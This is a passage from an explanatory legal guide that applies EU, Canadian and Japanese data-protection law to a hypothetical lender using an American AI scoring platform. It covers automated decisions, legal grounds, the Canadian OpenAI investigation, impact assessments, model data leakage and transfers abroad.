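The campaign group Liberties cites the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal shows how much harm a risk score can do, but it is an imperfect argument against the proposed change to Article 22. The current article might not have covered those cases, because officials reviewed the applications that the model rated as high risk, though often without knowing the reason for the rating.

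Businesses have generally supported the Omnibus as a way to simplify the GDPR. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*) complained that the package took a step in the wrong direction when the Council retreated from the GDPR changes. A high-volume lender would benefit from the Article 22 change because it could automate its refusals on the basis of the loan contract without a dispute over whether staff could have done the work.

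The member states seem to have dropped the rewrite of Article 22 early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to be gone from the Council's first compromise text, from February, and a later EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus*, described it as "no longer present". But the Council presidency had reached its fourth version by June, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), and the member states' position followed in October. EDRi's reading of the first draft therefore does not settle what the Council will defend in the negotiations.

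The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the centre-right EPP group alone had tabled 248 amendments that noyb rated as weakening privacy. For now, the lender must comply with the current Article 22.

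### Canada: assisting or replacing human judgment

PIPEDA applies to the lender's Ontario refusals whether a person or a program makes them. For example, its accuracy principle requires the lender to keep information accurate, complete and current enough to minimise the risk of basing a decision on inappropriate information. An outdated record of missed payments is a problem under this principle even if a loan officer reads it.

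Bill C-36 would add duties specific to automated systems. The House of Commons of Canada text defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The definition covers rules-based systems as well as machine learning, so the if-then rule that compares a score with 0.60 would qualify on its own. The system would still meet the definition if the lender added a loan officer.

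The bill's duties would apply to predictions, recommendations and decisions that "could have a legal or similarly significant effect". The law firm Gowling WLG notes that this threshold is higher than the "significant impact" in earlier reform legislation. A credit score should still meet it easily. The lender would have to publish a general account of its use of automated systems, explain individual results on request and let applicants make written representations to an employee able to review them. Unlike Article 22, the bill would not prohibit automated decisions. HR Reporter, in *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation*, describes these provisions as new for employers, who would owe job applicants the same duties.

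Since September 2023, section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act has required businesses to inform people when they make a decision based exclusively on automated processing of those people's personal information. A legal commentary published by Mondaq describes these as decisions made without independent human judgment. The section sets no threshold for how serious the decision must be, although IAB Canada (2022), an online advertising trade body, suggested that businesses concentrate on decisions with a material, direct or significant impact.

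A lender could avoid Quebec's rule by properly involving a person in the decision, but Bill C-36 would still apply. A trivial automated decision falls under Quebec's rule but not under the bill. The hypothetical lender would need to follow Quebec's rule, section 12.1, if it started lending there.

### Japan: the Rikunabi case

The APPI has no right comparable to Article 22, but its general rules can still stop a scoring service. Recruit Career ran Rikunabi, a major Japanese job site for students. From 2018 it also sold employers scores that predicted how likely each applicant was to decline a job offer.

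In the service's first version, employers sent Recruit Career students' applicant numbers linked to browser cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor). Recruit Career matched the cookies to browsing records from its site, calculated a score and returned it with the applicant number, which the employer could use to look up the student's name. Recruit Career treated the data as non-personal because it did not know who the students were. In a later version, it knew the students' identities.

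In August 2019 the Personal Information Protection Commission found that Recruit Career had passed on data about 7,983 students without valid consent, and issued a formal recommendation. In a second recommendation in December, it criticised the cookie version as a way around the purpose of the law. The commission also gave guidance to the employers that had bought the scores. The findings concerned consent and the way the companies handled the data, so the employers' promise not to use the scores to select applicants did not matter. Nor did the commission have to establish that any student lost a job because of a score.

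The Diet amended the APPI in 2020, and the changes took effect in April 2022. Under what is now Article 31, a company that expects a recipient to link data such as browsing records to an identifiable person must confirm that the person has consented before supplying the data. Article 19 prohibits businesses from using personal information in ways that could encourage or induce unlawful or unjust acts. The commission's guidelines give the example of an employer that uses applicants' data to discriminate illegally by sex or nationality. A credit model that discriminated in a similar way could raise the same problem.

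The commission also expects companies to disclose profiling when they state their purpose for using personal information. Its guidelines include, as an acceptable example, a statement that the company will analyse a person's data, calculate a credit score and supply the score to third parties. The lender's Japanese privacy notice should be as specific, because applicants could not tell from "to assess your application" that software predicts whether they will repay.

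### Four cases under the three laws

The table applies these rules to four ways the lender might use the platform. It includes Quebec's rule and Bill C-36 for comparison, although neither currently applies to the lender's Ontario customers.

| Use of the output | GDPR, Article 22 | PIPEDA and APPI: general rules most likely to matter | Quebec, section 12.1 | Bill C-36, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
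| Software refuses every score under 0.60 | Covered | Accurate data; clear purpose | Covered | Covered |
| Staff follow the score almost every time | Probably covered | The same, whoever decides | Covered if staff exercise no independent judgment | Covered |
| Fraud flag | Covered if it blocks the loan; usually not if an investigator decides | Accurate data; consent or an exception before sharing the flag | Covered if it blocks the loan | Covered |
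| Language model's summary that a loan officer reads | Usually not covered | Accurate summary; supervision of the platform | Usually not covered | Doubtful unless it contains a prediction or recommendation |

Automatic refusal of a loan application is the clearest case under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the lender must choose an exception before it switches the system on. In Ontario and Japan, the lender may automate the refusal without an exception if it meets the general rules.

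Suppose a lender's officers review all 12,000 low-scoring applications and approve 60, or 0.5%. This resembles the finding in SCHUFA that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The lender could argue that the model is good and that its officers agree with it for their own reasons, but it would need evidence that they examine facts beyond the score and have the power to depart from it. Without that evidence, it should treat the refusals as automated decisions under the GDPR. Under PIPEDA and the APPI, the same rules apply whether or not officers review the applications.

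If the platform's fraud detector stops a loan application immediately, software has refused the loan. If it sends the application to an investigator who checks the documents, contacts the applicant and then decides, Article 22 of the GDPR normally does not apply, because the flag itself causes only a short delay, which is rarely significant enough. The investigator's review must be genuine. In 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it had deactivated over suspected fraud, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

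The SCHUFA reasoning could also apply if the platform sold its fraud flags to several lenders who nearly always refused flagged applicants. In Japan, passing the flag to another lender would generally require the applicant's consent. PIPEDA allows some disclosures without consent to detect or prevent fraud, but only under specific conditions.

An applicant writes to a lender that she missed three payments during a hospital stay and has since returned to work. A language model summarises the letter, and a loan officer reads the summary and decides whether to lend. The summary does not rate the applicant, so it is harder to classify as a decision than a SCHUFA score. But if the model leaves out the hospital stay and the officer never opens the letter, the officer has not considered all the relevant data, which weakens the lender's claim to human involvement. If a regulator then treated a refusal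 as automated, Article 22(4) could also apply, because the letter contains health data.

Under Bill C-36, the model would count as a system that assists human judgment, but the duty to explain applies only to a prediction, recommendation or decision, and a plain summary may be none of these. If the lender asked the model to end each summary with "approve" or "refuse", the output would be a recommendation, and the lender would have to explain it on request.

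## Finding a legal ground and limiting the data

Before sending an application to the platform, the lender needs a legal justification for using the data that way. The GDPR requires one of six legal grounds. PIPEDA generally requires consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The APPI mainly requires the lender to state its purpose and keep to it.

### Grounds for scoring under the GDPR

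Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists the six grounds, and the lender could consider four of them. The contract ground covers steps that applicants request before signing a contract, such as assessing their loan application. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. A check of income and debts should meet that test, but an analysis of the applicant's supermarket purchases probably would not.

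Under national laws that implement the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender also has a legal obligation to check creditworthiness. This ground covers only data the directive allows lenders to use, which means necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The directive does not allow social networks as a source.

For fraud detection, the lender can rely on legitimate interests. It must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the applicant's interests do not override its own. Applicants can object to processing based on this ground. Consent is the weakest choice because it must be freely given and applicants can withdraw it at any time.

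Automated decisions must satisfy Article 22 as well as Article 6. The lender could rely on legitimate interests to calculate a score, but not to let software refuse the loan, because legitimate interests are not among Article 22's three exceptions.

### Sensitive data and data that reveal them

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits any use of sensitive data, not only its use in automated decisions. For a lender, the realistic exception is explicit consent. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly disclose the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

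A model can produce sensitive data from ordinary inputs. If a lender's model labels a loan applicant "probably ill" because of payments to a clinic, that label is health data even if it is wrong. Explicit consent would not let the lender use the label in a consumer credit score, because the Consumer Credit Directive excludes sensitive data from the creditworthiness assessment. The lender should remove such payments from the transaction data before the model receives it.

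The letter about missed payments during a hospital stay raises the same problem. The lender needs the applicant's explicit consent before a language model processes it. A better application form would ask only whether the applicant temporarily lost income and when the loss ended, so the loan officer would learn the relevant facts without the medical history.

### Consent and appropriate purpose in Canada

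Under section 6.1 of PIPEDA, consent is valid only if the lender can reasonably expect applicants to understand what they are agreeing to, including the consequences. In the 2018 guidelines, the Privacy Commissioner asks organisations to state prominently which information they collect, who receives it, why, and what harm could follow. The lender should therefore tell applicants on the form that software will score them and that a low score leads to refusal. It should also ask for express consent, because Canadian courts regard financial information as highly sensitive.

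Even with consent, section 5(3) of PIPEDA limits an organisation to purposes "that a reasonable person would consider are appropriate in the circumstances". Courts and the Commissioner consider how sensitive the information is, whether the organisation has a legitimate need, how well the practice meets that need, whether a less intrusive method exists at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate. Scoring loan applicants on their debts easily passes this test, but scoring them on their private messages would probably fail, even if every applicant had consented.

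### Stating a purpose in Japan

Under the APPI, a business generally doesn't need consent to collect and use personal information if it specifies its purpose and tells the person, as A&O Shearman explains. The purpose must be specific enough to disclose profiling. Under Japan's stricter financial-sector guidelines, lenders should also obtain the applicant's consent to the stated purpose and keep that purpose separate from the other contract terms. The APPI's ban on improper use (Article 19) applies even if the lender has stated its purpose properly.

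Collecting sensitive information, such as medical history or a criminal record, requires consent under Article 20(2). Under the Personal Information Protection Commission's guidelines, people give that consent when they supply the information themselves, so an applicant who mentions a hospital stay has consented to the lender collecting that information. The financial-sector guidelines are again stricter and allow lenders to collect or use health information only in listed situations.

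The APPI is much narrower than the GDPR on inferences. Under the commission's guidelines, information that merely suggests a sensitive fact, such as a record of someone buying religious books, is not sensitive information. A payment to a church could therefore be sensitive data in Germany but ordinary personal information in Japan.

The platform is outside Japan. According to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), Article 28 of the APPI generally requires separate consent for recipients outside Japan, in addition to Article 27's consent rule for third parties.

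### Can an old application train a new model?

The lender and the platform may both want to reuse applications as training data. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a new purpose must be compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards.

Retraining the lender's own repayment model on loans it made is closely linked to the original purpose. The case for using the files of the 144,000 applicants it refuses each year is weaker. The lender never learns whether they would have repaid, so the model has no outcome to learn from, and the lender would struggle to show that it needs the files. Training a general language model on applicants' letters has almost no link to their loans.

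In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify AI development if the developer passes the usual test. It also expects companies that deploy somebody else's model to assess whether the developer used personal data unlawfully to build it. The lender should therefore ask where the training data came from.

PIPEDA requires new consent for a new purpose unless an exception applies. The exception for statistics and research applies only if the organisation cannot achieve its purpose without the information, obtaining consent is impracticable, and the organisation notifies the Commissioner first.

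In Japan, the lender needs consent to change its stated purpose unless the new purpose is reasonably related to the original. It can avoid this limit by converting its files into "pseudonymously processed information", a legal category for data from which a business has removed the identifying details. The lender can then train its own model on the files once it has published the new purpose. It may entrust the work to a contractor, but it generally may not supply the files to another company for that company's own use.

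### Japan's exemption for statistics and AI

The APPI amendments that the Diet passed in July 2026 would allow more data sharing for training. Under the new Articles 30-2 and 31-3, which are not yet in force, businesses could supply personal data to third parties without consent if the data are used only to create statistics or similar analysis. They could also collect publicly available sensitive information for that purpose. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), AI development qualifies if the processing is comparable to statistical analysis.

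Suppose the lender wants to give 500,000 old loan files to a developer building a repayment model for the whole industry. According to One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Amendments to the APPI* (2026), the companies must publish certain information, including their names and the planned analysis, and agree in writing that the transfer is solely for this purpose. The developer may not use the files for anything else or pass them on. If it sold them or used them to deliver advertising for clients, it could face the new administrative surcharge.

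This exemption could also help a platform that wants to train its own model on customers' data. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* links the exemption to doubts about whether an AI provider handles data on a customer's behalf (entrustment). A platform could not rely on entrustment for general training, but it could receive the data under the exemption if both it and the lender met the conditions.

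The exemption was the main point of dispute in the Diet, according to Watanabe, because it lets companies share even medical histories with names and addresses attached. Jiji Press's *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communist Party voted against the bill, arguing that it could disadvantage the public. Some opposition parties had wanted to exclude sensitive information. Opponents also thought the surcharge was too weak because it applies only to serious violations affecting more than 1,000 people.

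The objection about names is strong. A developer may need names to link two companies' records about the same person, but a repayment model learns nothing useful from them. The lender can remove them before it shares the files, whatever the law permits.

The exemption does not allow anyone to use the shared data to make decisions about individuals. The International Bar Association's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* describes it as limited to "statistical or general-purpose analytical outputs", which excludes a score of 0.58 for a particular applicant. The developer may train a model on the shared files, and the lender may later use that model on new applicants, but the ordinary APPI rules apply to each new application. Searching the shared files for an applicant's payment history would break the exemption's conditions.

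It is still unclear which kinds of AI development will qualify. In August the commission said its rules would specify the conditions for statistical uses, including AI training, according to MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026).

### Legitimate interest in Bill C-36

Bill C-36 would keep consent as the general rule in Canada but add exceptions (House of Commons of Canada, section 18). An organisation could collect or use information without consent for an activity "necessary to provide a product or service that the individual has requested", if a reasonable person would expect it. Scoring a loan application would probably qualify.

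A second exception covers activities in which the organisation has a legitimate interest that outweighs any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on the individual. This is slightly stricter than the GDPR, which lets a company proceed unless the individual's interests override its own. If the two sides weigh the same, only the GDPR allows the company to proceed. The Canadian company would also have to record its interest, carry out a privacy impact assessment and take reasonable measures to reduce the harm. Miller Thomson notes that it would also have to describe these activities in its public privacy policy.

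Neither exception applies if the purpose is to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. This restriction should not affect ordinary credit scoring, because a score informs the lender's decision. The lender would need consent to use the same data to find applicants who could be persuaded to borrow more just before payday. Read literally, the restriction would also cover a message designed to get borrowers to pay on time, so the commission that enforces the act would have to clarify how far the restriction extends.

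For training, section 21 would let an organisation use information without consent for internal research and development if it de-identifies the information first. The lender could retrain its own model this way. The section covers use but not disclosure, so it would not let the lender give the files to a developer for the developer's own product.

### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

Canadian regulators have applied the current consent rules to a large AI developer. On 6 May 2026, the federal Privacy Commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on ChatGPT. The federal office had opened a case in April 2023 after a complaint, and all four regulators began a joint investigation in May 2023.

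Canadian privacy regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The full report, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), describes interviews with OpenAI employees and laboratory tests of ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. The investigation did not cover what business customers build with OpenAI's models, so the findings do not directly apply to a lender that uses one to summarise letters.

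The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose, but they found the collection of training data too broad. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible sources, including social media and discussion forums, which can contain information about health conditions, political views and children. They found that training on users' chats met the appropriate-purpose test, partly because OpenAI used a tool to filter out personal information.

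The federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners still found that OpenAI lacked valid consent to train on users' chats. They rejected its argument that people had given implied consent to training on their chats and public posts, because both sources could contain sensitive information and people would not have expected OpenAI to train models on them. Many users did not know that human trainers might read their conversations. The lender would have a similar problem if its form mentioned only the loan decision and the platform then trained on applicants' letters.

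The three commissioners also found that OpenAI had not explained clearly enough that its training data included posts from blogs, forums and social media. OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as maths and history, but not on information about people. Its warnings about errors were not prominent, and GPT-3.5 did not cite sources that users could check.

All four regulators found problems with access and retention. OpenAI's tool for exporting account data produced files that were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. When OpenAI could not verify that training data related to the person asking, it would say only whether that person's name appeared. It had released the models without a final deletion policy and had no retention schedule for data scraped from the web. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had failed its duty of accountability because it launched the service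 before dealing with these problems.

The regulators reached different outcomes because they enforce different statutes.

| Regulator | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Well-founded and conditionally resolved | OpenAI's measures and commitments will significantly reduce the remaining risk |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Well-founded and unresolved | The models rely on scraped data for which OpenAI cannot obtain the consent that provincial law requires |
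| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention | Quebec's law has its own requirements; the regulator made no finding on openness or accuracy |

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but changed its practices. It had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. For newer models, it built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in web data and chats before training. It also added web search with sources and adopted formal retention schedules.

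The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists further steps that OpenAI promised, with their deadlines. Within three months, OpenAI was to show people using ChatGPT without an account a notice about training before their first prompt. Within six months, it was to make data exports easier to read and confirm that it had protected retired datasets from reuse. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met every commitment.

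The federal commissioner accepted this partly because people's reasonable expectations have changed as the public has learned more about AI. That reasoning has a weakness, because a company could make a practice expected by continuing it for long enough. The filter is a better reason for the outcome because it reduces the personal information that goes into the models.

### Sending the platform less data

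The lender can avoid many of these problems by sending less data. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and PIPEDA limits collection in a similar way. Article 18 of the APPI restricts the lender to handling what its stated purpose requires, although the Act has no general minimisation principle.

The repayment model needs only its three inputs, but the platform's lookup step needs details such as a name and date of birth to find a credit file. If the lender looks up the file and calculates the ratio itself, it can send the platform just the three numbers and an application number. The fraud detector may still need an address, which the lender can send to that component alone.

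Personal data is harder to remove from letters. Software can replace names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders such as "PERSON_1", and the lender can restore the originals in the summary it gets back. The lender should mask each letter before sending it, or the platform's gateway log may keep the unmasked text. If the 4,000 monthly letters contained three names each and the software found 99% of them, the platform would still receive 120 names a month. A letter can also identify its writer without a name, for example by mentioning that she is the only midwife on a small island.

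### When pseudonymised data are still personal data

Replacing a name with an application number does not always take the data outside the GDPR. The Court of Justice considered this in *EDPS v SRB* (4 September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments after the bank collapsed. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

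The court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the data are personal for the organisation that collects them. The agency could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The lender must likewise tell German applicants about the platform, by name or as a category of recipient, even if it sends only coded applications.

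The platform has a weaker argument than Deloitte because it returns each score to a lender that can match the application number to a person. The court repeated its earlier case law that data can be personal for the company passing them on if the recipient can reasonably identify the people. The platform may also be able to identify applicants itself. If someone applies to two of its customers and one of them sends names, matching income and debts could link the coded application to the named one. The platform should therefore treat coded applications as personal data.

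The platform would have a better case with a sample of old applications that it uses only to test the speed of its servers. The lender could round the incomes, assign new random codes and keep no key, and the platform would return no results about individuals.

In Japan, the commission looks at a transfer from the sender's side. If the lender can match the application numbers to names, it is supplying personal data, even if the platform cannot identify anyone.

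## Assessing risks and transfers abroad before launch

An impact assessment is a written study of the risks that a planned use of personal data creates for people, and of the measures against those risks. The lender should do one while it can still change the design. The platform is in the United States, so the lender must also find a lawful way to send the applications there.

### When the GDPR requires an assessment

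Article 35 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires an assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. It names systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Credit scoring fits that description. Unlike Article 22, Article 35 omits the word "solely", so a lender needs an assessment even if a loan officer makes every decision.

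The duty falls on the lender as controller. Its assessment must contain at least:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned against those risks.

The lender must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate it must seek the views of applicants or their representatives. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when the platform replaces the model or the lender raises its threshold from 0.60 to 0.65.

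Article 36 requires the lender to consult the regulator before it starts processing data if the assessment shows a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Regulators interpret this to mean a risk that stays high after the lender's measures, although a literal reading would cover almost every assessment. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases. It can suspend these deadlines while it waits for information, so a lender that expects to consult should allow at least 14 weeks.

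In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft form for these assessments. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, comments were open until 9 June, after which national authorities would either adopt the form or align their own with it. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists nine signs of high risk. At least five apply to the lender: scoring, automated decisions with significant effects, large-scale processing, combined datasets, and processing that can keep people from getting a contract. Under older guidelines, two signs are usually enough to require an assessment.

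The form has separate questions about harm from processing that works as designed and harm from faults, accidents and attacks. An assessment that covered only hackers and outages would miss the applicants rejected by a model that works correctly.

The Digital Omnibus proposal would create EU-wide lists of processing that does or does not need an assessment, replacing the national lists. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) accepts that harmonisation can be a legitimate aim, but warns that wider exemptions could weaken prevention and reduce consultation with regulators. The lender is unlikely to be exempt while Article 35 still lists automated evaluation as requiring an assessment. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also require lenders that use high-risk credit scoring to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

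### Recommended in Canada and Japan

PIPEDA does not require private companies to carry out impact assessments. The Privacy Commissioner recommends them, and in 2023 Canada's federal, provincial and territorial regulators included them in their joint principles for generative AI. A company that skips the assessment may struggle to show that it took its accountability duty seriously.

Japan's commission published a paper in 2021 encouraging companies to do assessments voluntarily. Japanese law requires a special form of assessment mainly from public bodies that keep files linked to national identification numbers.

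Bill C-36 would require an assessment in Canada when an organisation relies on its legitimate interest instead of consent, and before it sends personal information abroad. The bill has no general requirement to assess high-risk or automated decisions. If the lender scored applicants on its own computers in Toronto, relying on the exception for services people request, it would need no assessment under the bill, but it would need one before sending the same three numbers to Texas. This distinction is odd because a wrongly refused applicant suffers the same harm wherever the server is.

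### The lender's assessment in numbers

Before launch, the lender runs the model on a month of recent applications without acting on the scores. The model would have refused 12,000 of them. Loan officers then recheck a random sample of 600 of these by hand and find 12 that the model would have wrongly refused because it received incorrect data about the applicant.

That is an error rate of 2%. Across all 12,000 refusals, it means 240 people wrongly refused each month, or 2,880 a year. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.2% and 3.5%, or 140 to 415 people a month.

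The 2% also leaves out people whose data were correct and who would have repaid. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 58 of every 100 applicants who score 0.58 would repay their loans. The lender refuses all 100 because it cannot tell which 58 would repay and would lose money on the rest. Better data will not help, because this is how the model is meant to work. The assessment must instead justify the threshold as proportionate.

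An average can hide a problem that affects one group. Suppose 150 of the 600 sampled files belong to applicants under 25, and the officers find six errors in those files and six in the other 450. The error rate is 4% for the young applicants and 1.3% for everyone else. With so few errors, chance might explain the gap, so the lender checks several hundred more files and gets similar rates. It traces the errors to the lookup step, where the software sometimes attaches a previous tenant's missed payments to an application. This affects young people more because they move often.

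Comparing applicants by ethnic origin can be harder than comparing them by age, because the lender already has their ages but Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin. The lender could ask volunteers for explicit consent to collect this data, though volunteers may differ from other applicants.

The lender chooses measures that address the cause of the errors. It improves the matching of credit files and sends officers only the 800 monthly refusals in which the address on the credit file differs from the one on the application. At 15 minutes each, these reviews take 200 hours a month, or one full-time officer and a part-time one. Reviewing every refusal would take about 19 officers. In a second test, the two measures together prevent 150 of the 240 errors.

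The lender also estimates how many people a leak at the platform would expose. The platform plans to keep its gateway logs for 90 days, so they would contain 120,000 applications with names. If the lender looks up the credit files itself and the platform keeps logs for 30 days, a leak would expose 40,000 records, each containing three numbers and an application number.

| Risk | Original design | Measure | Revised design |
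|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal because of wrong data | 240 people a month (2%) | Better matching; officers check 800 refusals | 90 people a month (0.75%) |
| More errors for applicants under 25 | 4%, against 1.3% for others | The same, plus a monthly check by age | 1.2%, against 0.6% for others |
| Leak of the platform's logs | 120,000 named applications | Lender does the lookup; 30-day logs | 40,000 coded applications |
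| Leak of applicants' letters | 4,000 letters in a 30-day log | Masking; zero retention | No stored letters, if the platform's settings match its contract |

Young applicants are still twice as likely as others to be affected by a data error, so the lender needs to improve the matching further. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for high risk, but ninety wrong refusals a month are easier to defend if applicants can get them corrected within days rather than months. If the lender can neither reduce the errors nor correct them quickly, it should consult the regulator before launch.

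### What the platform must supply

The lender cannot write this assessment alone, and its Article 28 contract obliges the platform to help. The lender should ask for:

- documentation of the model, including its version, intended use, known weaknesses, and the source and age of its training data
- test results, with error rates by group and the results of any privacy attacks the platform has tried
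- a list of subcontractors, with each one's task, its location and the places from which its staff can open data
- a map of every log and copy, with its retention period.

The EDPB form has fields for most of this, including each processor and sub-processor and its tasks, a retention period for each item of data, and quality thresholds. The EDPB also recommends a diagram of the data flows, and the platform's dataflow graph would serve as one.

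The lender needs to test the model itself rather than rely on the platform's error rates. A model that performs well on American borrowers may do worse on Germans, and the platform never learns which borrowers repaid the lender.

### What a model can leak

A model can reveal personal data even if nobody breaks into the platform. In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular person was in the training data. Models often fit examples they were trained on better than new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference. If the lender trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on their loans, learning that someone was in the training data would reveal that they had fallen behind.

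In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to recover the data behind them. For example, a dishonest employee with access to the scoring service knows an applicant's income, debt ratio and score of 0.58, but not the number of missed payments. The employee submits the same income and debt ratio with zero missed payments, then one, then two, until the model returns 0.58. The lender can make this harder by limiting queries, rounding scores, or having the platform return only "approve" or "refuse".

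Recent tests on language models give mixed results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on public web text, then used one of the strongest known membership attacks to try to tell the training texts from others. In realistic settings the attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its verdicts on individual texts were often unstable when the model was retrained, and many were no more reliable than a coin toss.

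Language models can also reproduce their training text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but little of most other books. Famous books appear many times in training data, so a letter that appears once is at much lower risk. The risk rises if a developer trains repeatedly on the same small set of letters.

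A good test result does not prove that a model is safe. Suppose the platform fine-tunes a model on the lender's letters, tries to extract 300 of them at random and recovers none. The true extraction rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a test of 300 letters would recover none about one time in twenty. One percent of the 48,000 letters the lender receives in a year is 480. The test also covers only one version of the model and the attacks the platform tried, and an unusual letter may be far easier to extract than the average one. The assessment should therefore record which attacks the platform ran and on which data.

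If the platform's model has never been trained on the lender's letters, it cannot leak them this way, so not training on them is a stronger measure than testing afterwards.

### Sending German applications to the United States

The GDPR allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only under certain conditions. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, a finding by the EU that a country, or a sector within it, protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law (Rijo, *Explaining data adequacy*, 2026). Japan has such a decision for private businesses, and Canada has one for organisations covered by PIPEDA.

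The European Commission's July 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. These companies certify to the US Department of Commerce that they will follow the framework's privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. The lender should check the department's public list to confirm that the platform's certification is current and covers this kind of data.

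The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. The EU's General Court upheld the current one in September 2025, according to Wery's *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the challenge, has appealed to the Court of Justice.

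Since then, the US Supreme Court has ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove an FTC commissioner without cause. The campaign group noyb titled its response *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In July 2026 the EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework, noting that the adequacy decision explicitly refers to the FTC's independence.

American and European officials said in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework, as Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in it that month. noyb's title overstates the immediate effect, because the adequacy decision remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the EU courts annul it. But the EDPB has a strong point, since the Commission relied on a protection for commissioners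 that no longer exists.

The lender should have a second route ready, because the 2020 judgment took effect immediately. This is usually the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a fixed text in which the platform promises to protect the data and to tell the lender about government demands for it where the law allows. The clauses do not bind the American government, so the lender and the platform must also carry out a transfer assessment, which examines whether American law and practice would prevent the platform from keeping its promises. They record their reasoning for the regulator.

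If the assessment finds a problem, the lender must add protection or stop the transfer. Encryption with a key held in Germany protects stored files, but a model normally needs decrypted data to produce a score. In its 2021 recommendations, the Board found no effective technical measure for a cloud processor that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access. Hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory might solve this, but regulators have not yet settled whether it does.

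Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told the November conference that *Slaughter* does not affect the other transfer tools, according to Duball. She is right about the FTC, because standard clauses do not depend on it. Latombe's case is a greater threat to the lender's second route because it challenges the independence of the American court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Transfer assessments for standard clauses usually rely on the same court, so a judgment in Latombe's favour could undermine both routes.

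### Sending Canadian and Japanese applications

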